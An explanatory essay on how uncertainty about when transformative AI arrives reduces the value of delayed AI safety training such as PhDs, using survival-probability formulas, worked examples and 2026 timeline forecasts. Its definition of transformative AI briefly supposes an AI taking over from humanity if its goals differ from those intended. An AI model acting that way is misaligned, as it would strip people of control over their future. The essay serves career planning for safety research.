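# Discounting the value of an AI safety researcher-year by arrival date

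## How the date of a research year affects its value

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today, from doing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, try to work out what happens inside them, and look for training methods that make them do what their developers intend. Some researchers train through master's degrees and PhDs, which can take six years or more. Others spend a few weeks or months in a fellowship with an established researcher, or learn on the job at AI companies and non-profit laboratories. All of these routes delay a researcher's first useful year of research.

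How much value is lost through that postponement depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to change civilisation, and nobody knows that date. A lot of safety work is preparation for such AI, so it has to be done before the AI appears. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts the threshold at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were not the ones people intended, or has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI past that point is transformative AI, and the arrival date is the date on which it appears. Ord chose this threshold because people would want most of their plans to produce results before it, since plans that produce results later will probably be heavily disrupted. In a July 2026 interview with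 Robert Wiblin, Ord called it the deadline for alignment, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

A method for keeping a powerful AI system under control is worth a great deal the year before the system is built and perhaps nothing the year after. A later year of research therefore has less expected value, because it is more likely to come after transformative AI has arrived. This discount reflects only the risk of being too late, not the preference for having good things sooner that economists often use to justify discounting the future. If everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2060, the discount on a research year in 2040 would be zero.

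### The general formula

Take one person deciding today how to train. Let *t* count calendar years from now, and let *L* be the training lag, the time between starting to train and doing useful research. The expected value *V* of that person's research is then a sum over all future years:

V = Σ S(t) × q(t − L) × w(t)

S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived by the end of year *t*. It starts close to 1 and can only fall. A timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, determines S(t) for every year. For example, if the chance of arrival within five years is 20%, then S(5) = 0.8.

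The middle term, q, is yearly output along the productivity ramp, the path by which a new researcher's output rises towards its peak. It is zero during training, then q(1) in the first working year, q(2) in the second, and so on. Its natural unit is the researcher-year, one year of full-time safety research by one person. Long training, such as a five-year PhD, can make up for the lost years only by raising q in later ones.

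The date weight, w(t), is how much a year of work counts because of its calendar date, apart from the risk that it comes too late. Ord, for instance, expects safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which would make w fall over time. Someone with no view on how w changes can set it to 1 for every date.

### A toy case

Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of either year 3 or year 10, with equal probability. One person trains for one year and another for four. After training, each works at full output until arrival, and every year has the same date weight.

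| Arrival | Productive years if ready after 1 year | Productive years if ready after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 3 | 2 | 0 |
| End of year 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 |

The formula gives the same totals. S(t) is 1 for the first three years and 0.5 for the next seven. The quick trainee works two years at full weight and seven at half weight, for a total of 5.5. The slow trainee works six years at half weight, for a total of 3.

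The slow route therefore has a retained value of 3/5.5, or about 55% of the expected research time. The inverse, 5.5/3 or about 1.8, is the break-even gain, the factor by which the longer training must raise yearly output to make up for the delay. If four years of training makes someone twice as productive as one year does, the slow route has the higher expected output, even though it has a 50% chance of producing nothing.

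Early and late arrival are equally likely, so the slow trainee's expected loss of 2.5 years has two parts. If arrival is early, the trainee loses two years of work, which adds one year to the expected loss. If arrival is late, the trainee loses three years, which adds one and a half. "Finishing too late" therefore describes only the smaller part of the loss. Most of it comes from the case where there was plenty of time, and is the ordinary loss from starting late on any job with an end date.

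The answer depends little on the assumption that research after arrival is worthless. If it instead keeps a fifth of its value up to year 10, the quick trainee's total rises to 6.2 and the slow trainee's to 3.6, and the break-even gain falls from 1.8 to 1.7. Scenario leverage, the effect of a year of work on the outcome if arrival is early relative to its effect if arrival is late, matters more. If work counts double when arrival is early, the quick trainee's total becomes 6.5 while the slow trainee's stays at 3, so the longer training has to multiply output by about 2.2 to break even.

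### Forecasts of arrival in late 2026

To apply this to a real career, a planner needs a curve for S(t), but forecasters offer very different ones, partly because they are timing different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes four dates: when developers build a system with given abilities, when humans drop out of AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and when any visible takeover occurs. Somebody choosing a degree cares most about the third date, the point of no return, but hardly anyone forecasts it directly.

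The shortest published timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The second milestone is much closer to Ord's threshold. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a planner who thinks a pause is likely should use later dates.

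Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of 15%, in the group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). Greenblatt added that these guesses could easily change on further reflection. The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, are at the long end. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, set them beside those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

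| Forecaster and date | Event | Median | Spread or related probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
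| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | – | A little under 30% chance by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range: 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | Patel |

Ord still gave 2038 as the median in July. Ord also reproduces a chart of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human ability across the board) from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The average forecast drops from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year window. The Metaculus distribution that Ord shows has the same shape as the individual ones, with an early peak and a long right tail.

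Kokotajlo's early-2026 row is already out of date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from 2028 (in April 2025) to the end of 2029 (that August) and December 2030 (in January 2026). The median then moved earlier again. In August 2026, in the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Brendan Halstead still gave only a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by January 2030. The leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using such an AI for coding, which is a lower bar than replacing its researchers. Three months later, every author expected AI to meet the higher bar in 2027.

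METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations from the new figure put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the figure, the median is February 2027.

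This relies heavily on one assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it was open to more than one plausible reading. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings but later doubted the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that Anthropic may have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth of that power would speed up progress by about 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls behind some estimates of AI's contribution. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to have frontier AI instead of an older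 model, the median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up closer to 1.3 times.

Tadepalli's other main objection matters more for anyone planning a career. METR measured the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly accept that this may come soon. They doubt the next step, from systems that excel at AI research to systems that beat experts at everything, because it may need data from fields where data is slow to collect. The assessment provides no evidence about that step. Ord adds a further delay, since a newly built superintelligent system might need anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to reach senior-level competence. On this view, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and transformative AI much later. An AI that replaces AI researchers may well replace human safety researchers too, but that would be a different kind of loss from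 missing the deadline.

For a student, the disagreement matters only through a few values of S. Someone who begins a two-year course in January 2027 will be ready in January 2029. Kokotajlo gives a better than even chance that AI surpasses every human expert before then, and Erdil gives about 20%. If that event closes the window, the probability of finishing the course in time is below 0.5 on Kokotajlo's view and about 0.8 on Erdil's. These probabilities differ by a factor of at least 1.6, about the size of the break-even gain in the toy case. That is enough to change a close decision, but not one in which the longer training makes a person several times more productive.

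### Why the median alone misleads

People tend to plan as if arrival will come at about a forecaster's median date, which can go badly wrong because the forecast may be spread over decades. Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution. Its median was 2030, about four years away, but it gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years out. Its most likely single year was 2028, yet it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. It put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

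Those shares imply that training ending in January 2029 had a 72% chance of finishing before arrival. The chance was 37% for training ending in January 2033 and 24% for training ending in January 2037. A planner who assumed arrival in 2030 would have wrongly treated the 2029 finish as safe and the other two as worthless.

Two people with the same median arrival date can rightly choose different training. Suppose one is certain that arrival comes at the end of year 5, and the other gives equal chances to the ends of years 1, 5 and 15. On the first view, someone ready after one year gets four productive years and someone ready after four years gets one, so the longer training must quadruple yearly output to break even. On the second view, they can expect six and four productive years, so the longer training only has to raise yearly output by a factor of 1.5. Nearly all of the slower trainee's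 expected work comes from the one-in-three chance that arrival is in year 15.

The far tail of a long timeline forecast should carry less weight in the sum than its probability suggests. Ord's 80% range runs to 100 years, which is longer than any career, and a research year in the 2050s may be worth less for reasons other than missing the deadline. The early years of the curve deserve more care because fast and slow routes differ most there.

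Ord's example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. With a 20% chance of arrival within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Five years of training loses more, because a book's value comes all at once, while the researcher also gives up the work they could have done sooner after a shorter course. Even so, Ord thinks slow options such as completing a PhD or training promising students in AI safety can be worthwhile. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the runner-up. That guess predates METR's assessment, and anyone who has since moved probability towards 2027 and 2028 should lower the share.

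Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Given this uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback. Testing a training route against that rule requires a survival probability for each year, meaning the chance that such an AI has not yet arrived. Few students have these estimates, and the simplest substitute is to assume a constant yearly chance of arrival.

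## A constant yearly chance of arrival and the cost of one year's delay

Suppose that in every year that begins without transformative AI, the chance of its arriving before the year ends is the same number, *h*. This is the yearly arrival chance, or hazard rate. The survival probability then shrinks by the same proportion each year:

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a constant 5% chance of arrival each year, the chance of no arrival is 95% after one year, 77% after five and 36% after twenty. This single rate replaces the whole timeline distribution, which makes the value lost to a delay easy to calculate.

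In 2022, two people priced a year's delay with and without this assumption and got very different answers. tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, urged effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, to spend a few months finding out whether they could do technical safety research. A footnote put the cost of delaying a policy career by one year at 10–20% of its lifetime impact. (tlevin is the username of Trevor Levin, who decided in 2023 that most of these people should work on AI governance instead, but still stood by a lot of the reasoning.)

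### A fixed arrival date

The footnote assumes that AI arrives in roughly 20 years and that a policy career brings about four promotions before then, each of which roughly triples the person's impact. It gives no working, but the range is easy to reproduce by varying the time between promotions. With a promotion every four years, the person spends four years at each of five levels of impact (1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units a year), for a total of 484 units. Someone who starts a year late has one less year at the top level, which loses 81 units, or 17% of the total. If promotions come every three years, the person spends the last eight years at the top level and the loss is 10.5%.

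The loss is large because starting a year late removes the last year of work, which is the best one. tlevin added that research careers may depend less on their final years, which would make the figure lower, possibly much lower. For example, someone equally productive in all 20 years loses only 5% of their total output.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, replied two days later that this calculation works only if AI is certain to arrive in year 20. For most people, 20 years is a median estimate, which leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, when the researcher would be most productive. Todd suggested assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, *h*, instead. With *h* at 5% and output growing 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, a year's delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%.

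### Rebuilding the 6.6%

Todd's comment does not give the length of the career, but assuming 40 years gives nearly the same answer. If output is 1 in the first working year, it grows to 1.3 in the second and 1.69 in the third, passes 86 in year 18 and stays at 100 from year 19 on. Multiplying each year's output by the survival probability gives 176.5 units for the first 18 years and 510.5 for the other 22, or 687 in all.

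Starting a year later moves every working year one calendar year further away, which makes each of them 5% less likely to come in time. This reduces the total by 5%, whatever the shape of the productivity ramp. The retirement date stays the same, so the person also loses the 40th working year. That year had an output of 100 and a 12.9% chance of coming in time, so it was worth 12.9 units, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the loss. The delay therefore reduces the career's expected value by about 6.8%, or about 6.6% if the career is a year or two longer. A three-month trial of the kind tlevin recommended would reduce it by around 1.7%.

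Todd's figure is lower than tlevin's because Todd spreads the arrival date over many years, while tlevin fixes it at year 20. A 5% yearly chance gives an average wait of 20 years, the same as tlevin's, but a median of only 13.5 years. If the career in Todd's model always ended in year 20, a year's delay would reduce its impact by 17.5%. With a spread of dates, the career may include many more peak years, so losing one matters less. Under Todd's assumptions, 64% of the career's expected impact comes after year 20, when work has no value in the fixed-date model.

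The constant-chance model is also much less sensitive to how steep the ramp is. The loss from a year's delay is 6.0% if output peaks at 10 times its starting level and 5.7% if output is flat. The loss therefore hardly depends on whether a safety researcher's output climbs as steeply as a policy official's influence.

The risk of AI arriving accounts for only part of the loss. With the same ramp and no deadline, a year's delay would still lose 3.9% of the value, which is one peak year out of the 40-year total. The risk of arrival adds about 3 points to this. It takes 5 points directly, but it also makes losing the final working year matter less, because that year has only a 13% chance of being useful.

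These figures assume that the person learns nothing during the year of delay. If a year of training moves someone as far up the ramp as a year of work, they start at 1.3 and lose only the first year's output, about 0.14% of the total. The actual loss depends on how far the training moves them up the ramp, and some training may do this faster than a job would. Todd's rule of thumb was that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises future productivity by about 7%, or leads to a path that is 7% better, which Todd thought might be "pretty achievable". The 7% increase has to apply to the peak as well, because someone who starts 7% higher but still levels off at 100 saves only about three months of climbing.

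### From a median to a yearly chance

Forecasters usually publish a median arrival date. If the median is *M* years away, the survival probability after *M* years is one half, so (1 − h)^M = 0.5 and

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/M)

Dividing 50% by the number of years gives too low a yearly chance, because each year's chance applies only to the cases in which AI has not yet arrived. For a 20-year median, it gives 2.5% instead of 3.4%. The last column below shows the results for Todd's 40-year career, recalculated at each yearly chance.

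| Median arrival | Yearly arrival chance | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| 3 years | 20.6% | 20.7% |

As the median time to AI's arrival gets shorter, the cost of one year's delay approaches the yearly chance of arrival, because retirement hardly matters. Someone with a five-year median has only a 1 in 256 chance of reaching the end of a 40-year career before AI arrives.

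Todd's 5% is reasonable for someone who agrees with Ord, whose 2038 median is about 12 years away and converts to 5.6% a year. It is probably too low for Todd. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes several forecasts from 2025 that were much too slow, including one that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. An error about a benchmark does not convert directly into a yearly chance of arrival, but in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the fastest of Todd's three scenarios had artificial general intelligence arriving around 2030 and perhaps as early as 2028. The three-year or five-year row suits someone whose median falls there.

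A shorter median also shifts expected impact towards the earlier years of a career. With a 5% yearly chance of arrival, Todd's hypothetical worker gets 74% of their expected impact from year 19 onwards. That share falls to 49% with a five-year median and 24% with a three-year median. Once the median is below about 2.6 years, the yearly chance of arrival outweighs the 30% growth in output, and the first working year has the highest expected value.

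Todd drew on the same trade-off in the interview. A person's ability to help rises with experience, perhaps 10 or 100 times over a decade in government, while each person's leverage falls as more people take up the problem. Todd advised aiming for the year in which the two curves cross. Strictly, the best year is the one in which the product of ability, leverage and the chance of being in time is highest. Todd thought most young people should aim for somewhat later than the fastest scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from preparation, could concentrate on early arrival.

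### The break-even gain

With a constant yearly chance, no fixed retirement date and equal date weights, the break-even gain has a very simple form. If *k* counts working years, so that working year *k* falls in calendar year L + k, the general formula becomes

V(L) = Σ (1 − h)^(L + k) × q(k) = (1 − h)^L × V(0)

The factor in front, (1 − h)^L, is S(L), the survival probability over the delay. It is the same for every *k*, so it factors out of the sum, and the retained value is S(L) however fast output rises. If training multiplies output in every working year by *g*, the gain just offsets the delay when g × S(L) = 1, so the break-even gain is 1/S(L).

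This works because the yearly chance of arrival stays the same however many years have passed. Someone who finishes a five-year course before AI arrives has the same prospects as someone starting work today, so their only risk was that AI would arrive during the course. Output also has to stop growing eventually, or the sum could be infinite. If the delay lasts L years and the median time to arrival is M years, the break-even gain in output is a factor of 2^(L/M), so a delay as long as the median always requires output to double.

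| Median arrival | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| 10 years | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 5 years | 1.15 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 1.59 | 3.17 |

One year of training is easy to justify in most of this table. Five years is easy to justify with a 20-year median, but with a three-year median it has to more than triple a person's output in every later year. Accounting for retirement raises the required gains, mostly for people who expect a long wait. In Todd's 40-year career, a five-year delay has to multiply later yearly output by 1.37 instead of 1.19 with a 20-year median, and by 2.05 instead of 2 with a five-year median.

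### When the yearly chance rises or falls

tlevin welcomed Todd's calculation but doubted that the yearly chance was constant. The conventional view in 2022, as tlevin saw it, was that the risk would be low for about a decade and rise in the 2030s. In that case a flat 5% undervalues work done before then. The decision tlevin had in mind was whether to spend a year on community-building, which produces new technical researchers a few years later, or to begin a policy career immediately. A flat rate, tlevin argued, would tilt that choice towards the policy career.

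Todd reran the calculation with a yearly chance of arrival of 2% for the first ten years and 7% after that. The loss from a year's delay rose to 8%, and a calculation assuming a 40-year career gives the same figure. The loss rose despite the lower chance in the first decade because 96% of the career's expected output comes in year 10 or later, and each year of delay now reduces that output by 7% instead of 5%. For a career that starts slowly, the yearly chance around the most productive years matters far more than the chance this year.

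The rerun covers only the expected impact lost by delaying the policy career, which rises by 21% when measured in units of first-year output. But community-building becomes more valuable too, because research done in year 5 is worth 17% more than at a flat 5%, and research done in year 10 is worth 36% more. So tlevin's objection holds if most of the new research comes towards the end of the quiet decade, but not if most of it comes within five years. Todd also warned that community-building needs its own discount rate, since its value depends on how the field grows.

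In some forecasts from 2026, the yearly chance is far from constant. The probabilities for each presidential term that Forethought took from Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution imply a yearly chance of about 11% until January 2029, 15% over the following term and 10% over the one after that. From 2037 to 2051, the yearly chance averages about 6%. A constant chance with the same four-year median would be 16% a year, and would leave only a 1% chance that AI is more than 25 years away, compared with 10% in Kokotajlo's distribution. The constant-chance model therefore gives little weight to much of the period in which a long course would be useful.

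It is even harder to treat the yearly chance as constant in the November forecasts. The 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 amounts to a yearly chance of roughly 31–60%. If that chance stayed constant, a one-year course would have to multiply output by 1.5 to 2.5. But if no such AI arrives by the end of 2027, these forecasters may well have overestimated how close it was, and a lower yearly chance would be reasonable after that. 1/S(L) overstates the gain that training needs when the yearly chance falls over time, and understates it when the chance rises, as in Todd's rerun.

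A constant yearly chance fits one large group's forecasts fairly well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening before 2040, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Combining these answers gives a yearly chance of about 1.6% until 2039, 2.6–2.7% from then until 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century.

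At a 2% yearly chance of arrival, a year's delay reduces the lifetime impact of Todd's hypothetical worker by 4.9%. Retirement accounts for more of this loss than AI does, since 2.9 points come from losing the final year of work. But the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and AI was already progressing faster than the panel's short-range forecasts. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

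## A six-year PhD set against a forecast of arrival

A student with a full forecast doesn't need to assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, because the forecast gives the probability of finishing in time. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) calculates this probability for a six-year PhD. Alex Lawsen was an adviser at 80,000 Hours but wrote the post as a personal view.

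Lawsen used a Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence with a median of July 2027. The forecast put 9% on the milestone having already been reached and 41% on dates after January 2029, then about six years away. If the milestone had not yet been reached, the chance that it would come after a six-year PhD was therefore 41/91, or 45%. Lawsen reasoned that if work after arrival is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value. Training would make up for the delay if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact (91/41 is 2.2).

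Metaculus runs separate questions on weaker and stronger versions of the milestone. The July 2027 median fits the weaker one, which Anthony (2020) posed in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The stronger version also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from written instructions. Its median in mid-2023 was October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. With that median and a constant yearly chance of arrival, Lawsen's student would have had a better than 60% chance of finishing before the milestone arrived. Even the stronger milestone may fall short of transformative AI, so the 45% estimate was probably too low.

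Lawsen didn't trust the curve much either, and thought it should be flatter because such predictions are difficult. A flatter curve helps the case for a PhD only when the median falls before graduation, as it did here. If the median is 2050, flattening the curve moves some probability into the years of study.

### From the chance of finishing to the value retained

Lawsen used the 45%, which is a survival probability, as a share of value. The two are equal for work that delivers its value all at once. In Forethought's essay, for example, Ord's book has an 80% chance of being in time and so keeps 80% of its value.

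A career produces work every year. If yearly output is flat and every date has the same weight, the retained value after a delay of *L* years is

R(L) = (sum of S(t) over all years after L) / (sum of S(t) over all years from now)

This is the expected working time left after the delay, divided by the expected working time from now. It can be higher or lower than S(L).

Suppose AI arrives at the end of either year 4 or year 20, with equal probability, and training takes five years. Someone who starts work now can expect 12 years of useful work. Someone who trains first has a 50% chance of getting 15 years, or 7.5 on average. The retained value is 7.5/12, or 62.5%, although the chance of finishing in time is only 50%. If AI is certain to arrive at the end of year 10, the trainee will finish in time but work five years instead of ten, so the retained value is 50%.

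The formula can also be written as

R(L) = S(L) × (expected working time from L, if AI has not arrived) / (expected working time from now)

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and there is no retirement, the two expected times are equal and Lawsen's step is exact. When the yearly chance falls over time, someone who finishes before arrival can expect more years of useful work than they could have at the start, so the survival probability understates the value retained.

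The 2023 Metaculus curve was of this kind. The percentages that Lawsen read from it imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 13% until January 2029 and about 6% from then until 2050. If the 6% continued after 2050 and the person retired 40 years after the decision, starting work at once would have given 10.3 expected years of useful work. A PhD student had a 45% chance of finishing before arrival, but could then have expected 14.1 useful years. The PhD therefore retained about 62% of the value of starting at once, and the break-even gain was 1.6 instead of 2.2.

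### A PhD from January 2027 to January 2033

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives almost the same fraction as Lawsen's. It put 10% on arrival within a year, which has not happened, and 37% on arrival after January 2033. Dividing 37 by the remaining 90 gives a 41% chance of finishing the PhD in time.

The newest forecast predicts a much earlier arrival. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. We can extend this forecast to 2033 by assuming that, if such AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's earlier distribution holds for the following years. The chance of finishing a six-year PhD before such AI arrives is then between 16% and 30%.

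The table applies both methods to several forecasts, assuming that the yearly chance of arrival is constant between the published dates and that the researcher retires in January 2067. The expert row uses the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Forecast | Chance of finishing in time | Break-even gain for a one-off result | Value retained by a career | Break-even gain for a career |
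|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, spring 2026 | 91% | 1.1 | 79% | 1.3 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 73% | 1.4 | 74% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 41% | 2.4 | 55% | 1.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35% before 2028 | 30% | 3.3 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 65% before 2028 | 16% | 6.2 | 51% | 2.0 |

On the newest forecast, then, a six-year PhD has to roughly double a person's yearly output to be worthwhile. The experts' row deserves less weight than its sample size suggests, because experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

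The last two rows have very different chances of arrival in 2027 but nearly the same break-even gain for a career. If AI arrives in 2027, someone who starts work today gets less than a year of useful research, so the PhD student has lost very little by comparison. Nearly all the expected working time comes from cases where AI arrives later, and the two rows match in those cases. But for a researcher who hopes to produce one decisive result, only the chance of finishing in time matters.

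This makes the forecast for 2028 to 2032 more important than the one for 2027. If the yearly chance stayed at 35% until AI arrived, only 7.5% of six-year PhDs would finish in time, and the break-even gain would be about 13. Few forecasters expect the chance to stay that high. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder, a much lower bar, would arrive after January 2035, though the group's forecasts have since moved earlier. A student who accepts the November forecast would benefit from asking what they would believe in January 2028 if it had turned out wrong.

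### What happens during the PhD

All of these figures rest on the assumption that a PhD student produces nothing for six years. Lawsen called that model "badly wrong" and thought a PhD was usually closer to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD may consist largely of classes. Lawsen's two examples, Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a PhD, don't show what a typical student produces. If students produce nothing for two years and then half as much as they would in a job, the break-even gain on the newest forecast falls from 1.9–2.0 to 1.6–1.7.

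Learning matters even more. In Lawsen's view, a PhD removes the most junior years from a career without delaying the later ones. Suppose that a researcher's output would grow by 30% a year for six years and then level off, and that a PhD student learns as fast as someone in a job. Even if the student publishes nothing, they lose only the six least productive years and keep about 75% of the value on the newest forecast. To break even, the PhD then has to make them about 1.35 times as productive as six years of work experience would have.

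Students may not learn as fast. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that people learn most from quick feedback, whereas a PhD project can take years and a student may see their supervisor once a week. On the other hand, jacquesthibs, an independent researcher, commented on Lawsen's post that skipping a PhD had made it harder to learn rigour, publish papers and gain credibility. Jacquesthibs had skipped it partly because industry paid better, and still thought the freedom to learn only the useful skills was worth it.

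PhDs also vary in length from three to seven years, depending on the country. A three-year PhD with no output during training has a break-even gain of 1.4–1.5 under the newest forecast. For a student who could get into either, choosing a three-year programme over a six-year one may therefore matter more than which forecast in the table is right.

For jobs that require a PhD, starting work sooner means taking a different job. Lawsen pointed out that the first years of that job are also mostly spent learning the basics. The choice is then between two whole careers, and either could be several times better than the other for reasons unrelated to when AI arrives. Many safety jobs don't require a PhD, and Lawsen thought it was a mistake to start one before checking whether it was possible to do safety work without it.

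Lawsen also makes two points that count against a PhD. First, a short timeline is more likely to be right if today's methods lead directly to powerful AI, and academics find it harder than company researchers to work on the most advanced models. Second, a student may be unable to work on anything relevant to safety, and the PhD would then produce nothing useful until it ends.

### Whether shorter timelines should raise the bar

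Lawsen put timelines second mainly because of personal fit. The quality of supervision, the size and closeness of the research group, the amount of coursework and the student's temperament can all change what a PhD is worth, and Lawsen suspected that fit matters far more for PhDs than for most career choices. The post doesn't measure this variation, but the largest career gain in the table (2.0) is only about one and a half times the smallest (1.3), and the difference in value between a good PhD and a bad one is plausibly greater than that.

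Tristan Cook replied that none of this showed that the decision hardly depends on timelines. Cook argued that if arrival is closer than people used to think, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should be a better fit. Lawsen answered that the ideal number had probably changed less than Cook thought, and doubted that anyone should allocate people by first deciding what share of the community belongs on each path.

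Cook's point doesn't depend on central planning, however. Suppose 100 applicants would each multiply their later output by doing a PhD, with multipliers spread evenly from 1 to 3. Ord's forecast sets the bar at 1.4, so 80 of them should start, but only 55 should if the other forecast is right and the bar is 1.9. Fit determines which applicants clear each bar, but the right choice for 25 of them depends on the forecast, so an adviser who tells everyone to ignore timelines would advise those 25 wrongly.

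Todd agreed with Lawsen about fit, and agreed that moving the median arrival date from 25 years away to 20 would make little difference. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and no retirement, this shift raises the break-even gain for a six-year delay only from 1.18 to 1.23. Todd thought the probability of arrival within ten years mattered much more. The same calculation supports this, since the break-even gain is 1.5 with a ten-year median and 2.3 with a five-year one. Todd also argued that earlier work counts for more than later work, which would raise every break-even gain in the table.

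### Leaving early and starting late

A student can leave a PhD if AI starts to look close. Someone who began a six-year PhD in early 2023 now has about two years left, and leaving won't recover the time already spent. On the newest forecast, finishing is worthwhile if it makes them at least about 1.3 times as productive as they would be if they left today. If they produce half as much research in those two years as they would in a job, the threshold falls below 1.2. Most students who are near the end and working on something relevant should probably finish.

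Being able to leave makes starting a PhD less risky, but being able to start later is also valuable. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of year 6 or year 26, and everyone learns which after two years. A PhD takes six years and multiplies later output by *g*. The table gives each plan's output in years of ordinary work.

| Plan | AI in year 6 | AI in year 26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
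| Work, with no PhD | 6 | 26 | 16 |
| Start a PhD now and always finish | 0 | 20g | 10g |
| Start a PhD now, leave if AI is close | 4 | 20g | 2 + 10g |
| Work now, start a PhD if AI is far off | 6 | 2 + 18g | 4 + 9g |

If the researcher can leave the PhD early, starting it beats working without one when *g* is above 1.4, rather than 1.6. But if *g* is between about 1.3 and 2, the best plan is to work for two years and then start the PhD if AI turns out to be far off. Starting now is best only if the PhD more than doubles output.

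Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, but also that someone whose timelines shorten because AI has arrived can no longer switch. Someone who learns that AI is further away than expected still has time to act. This difference favours acting as if timelines are short, though Lawsen wasn't sure which way the two considerations pointed overall.

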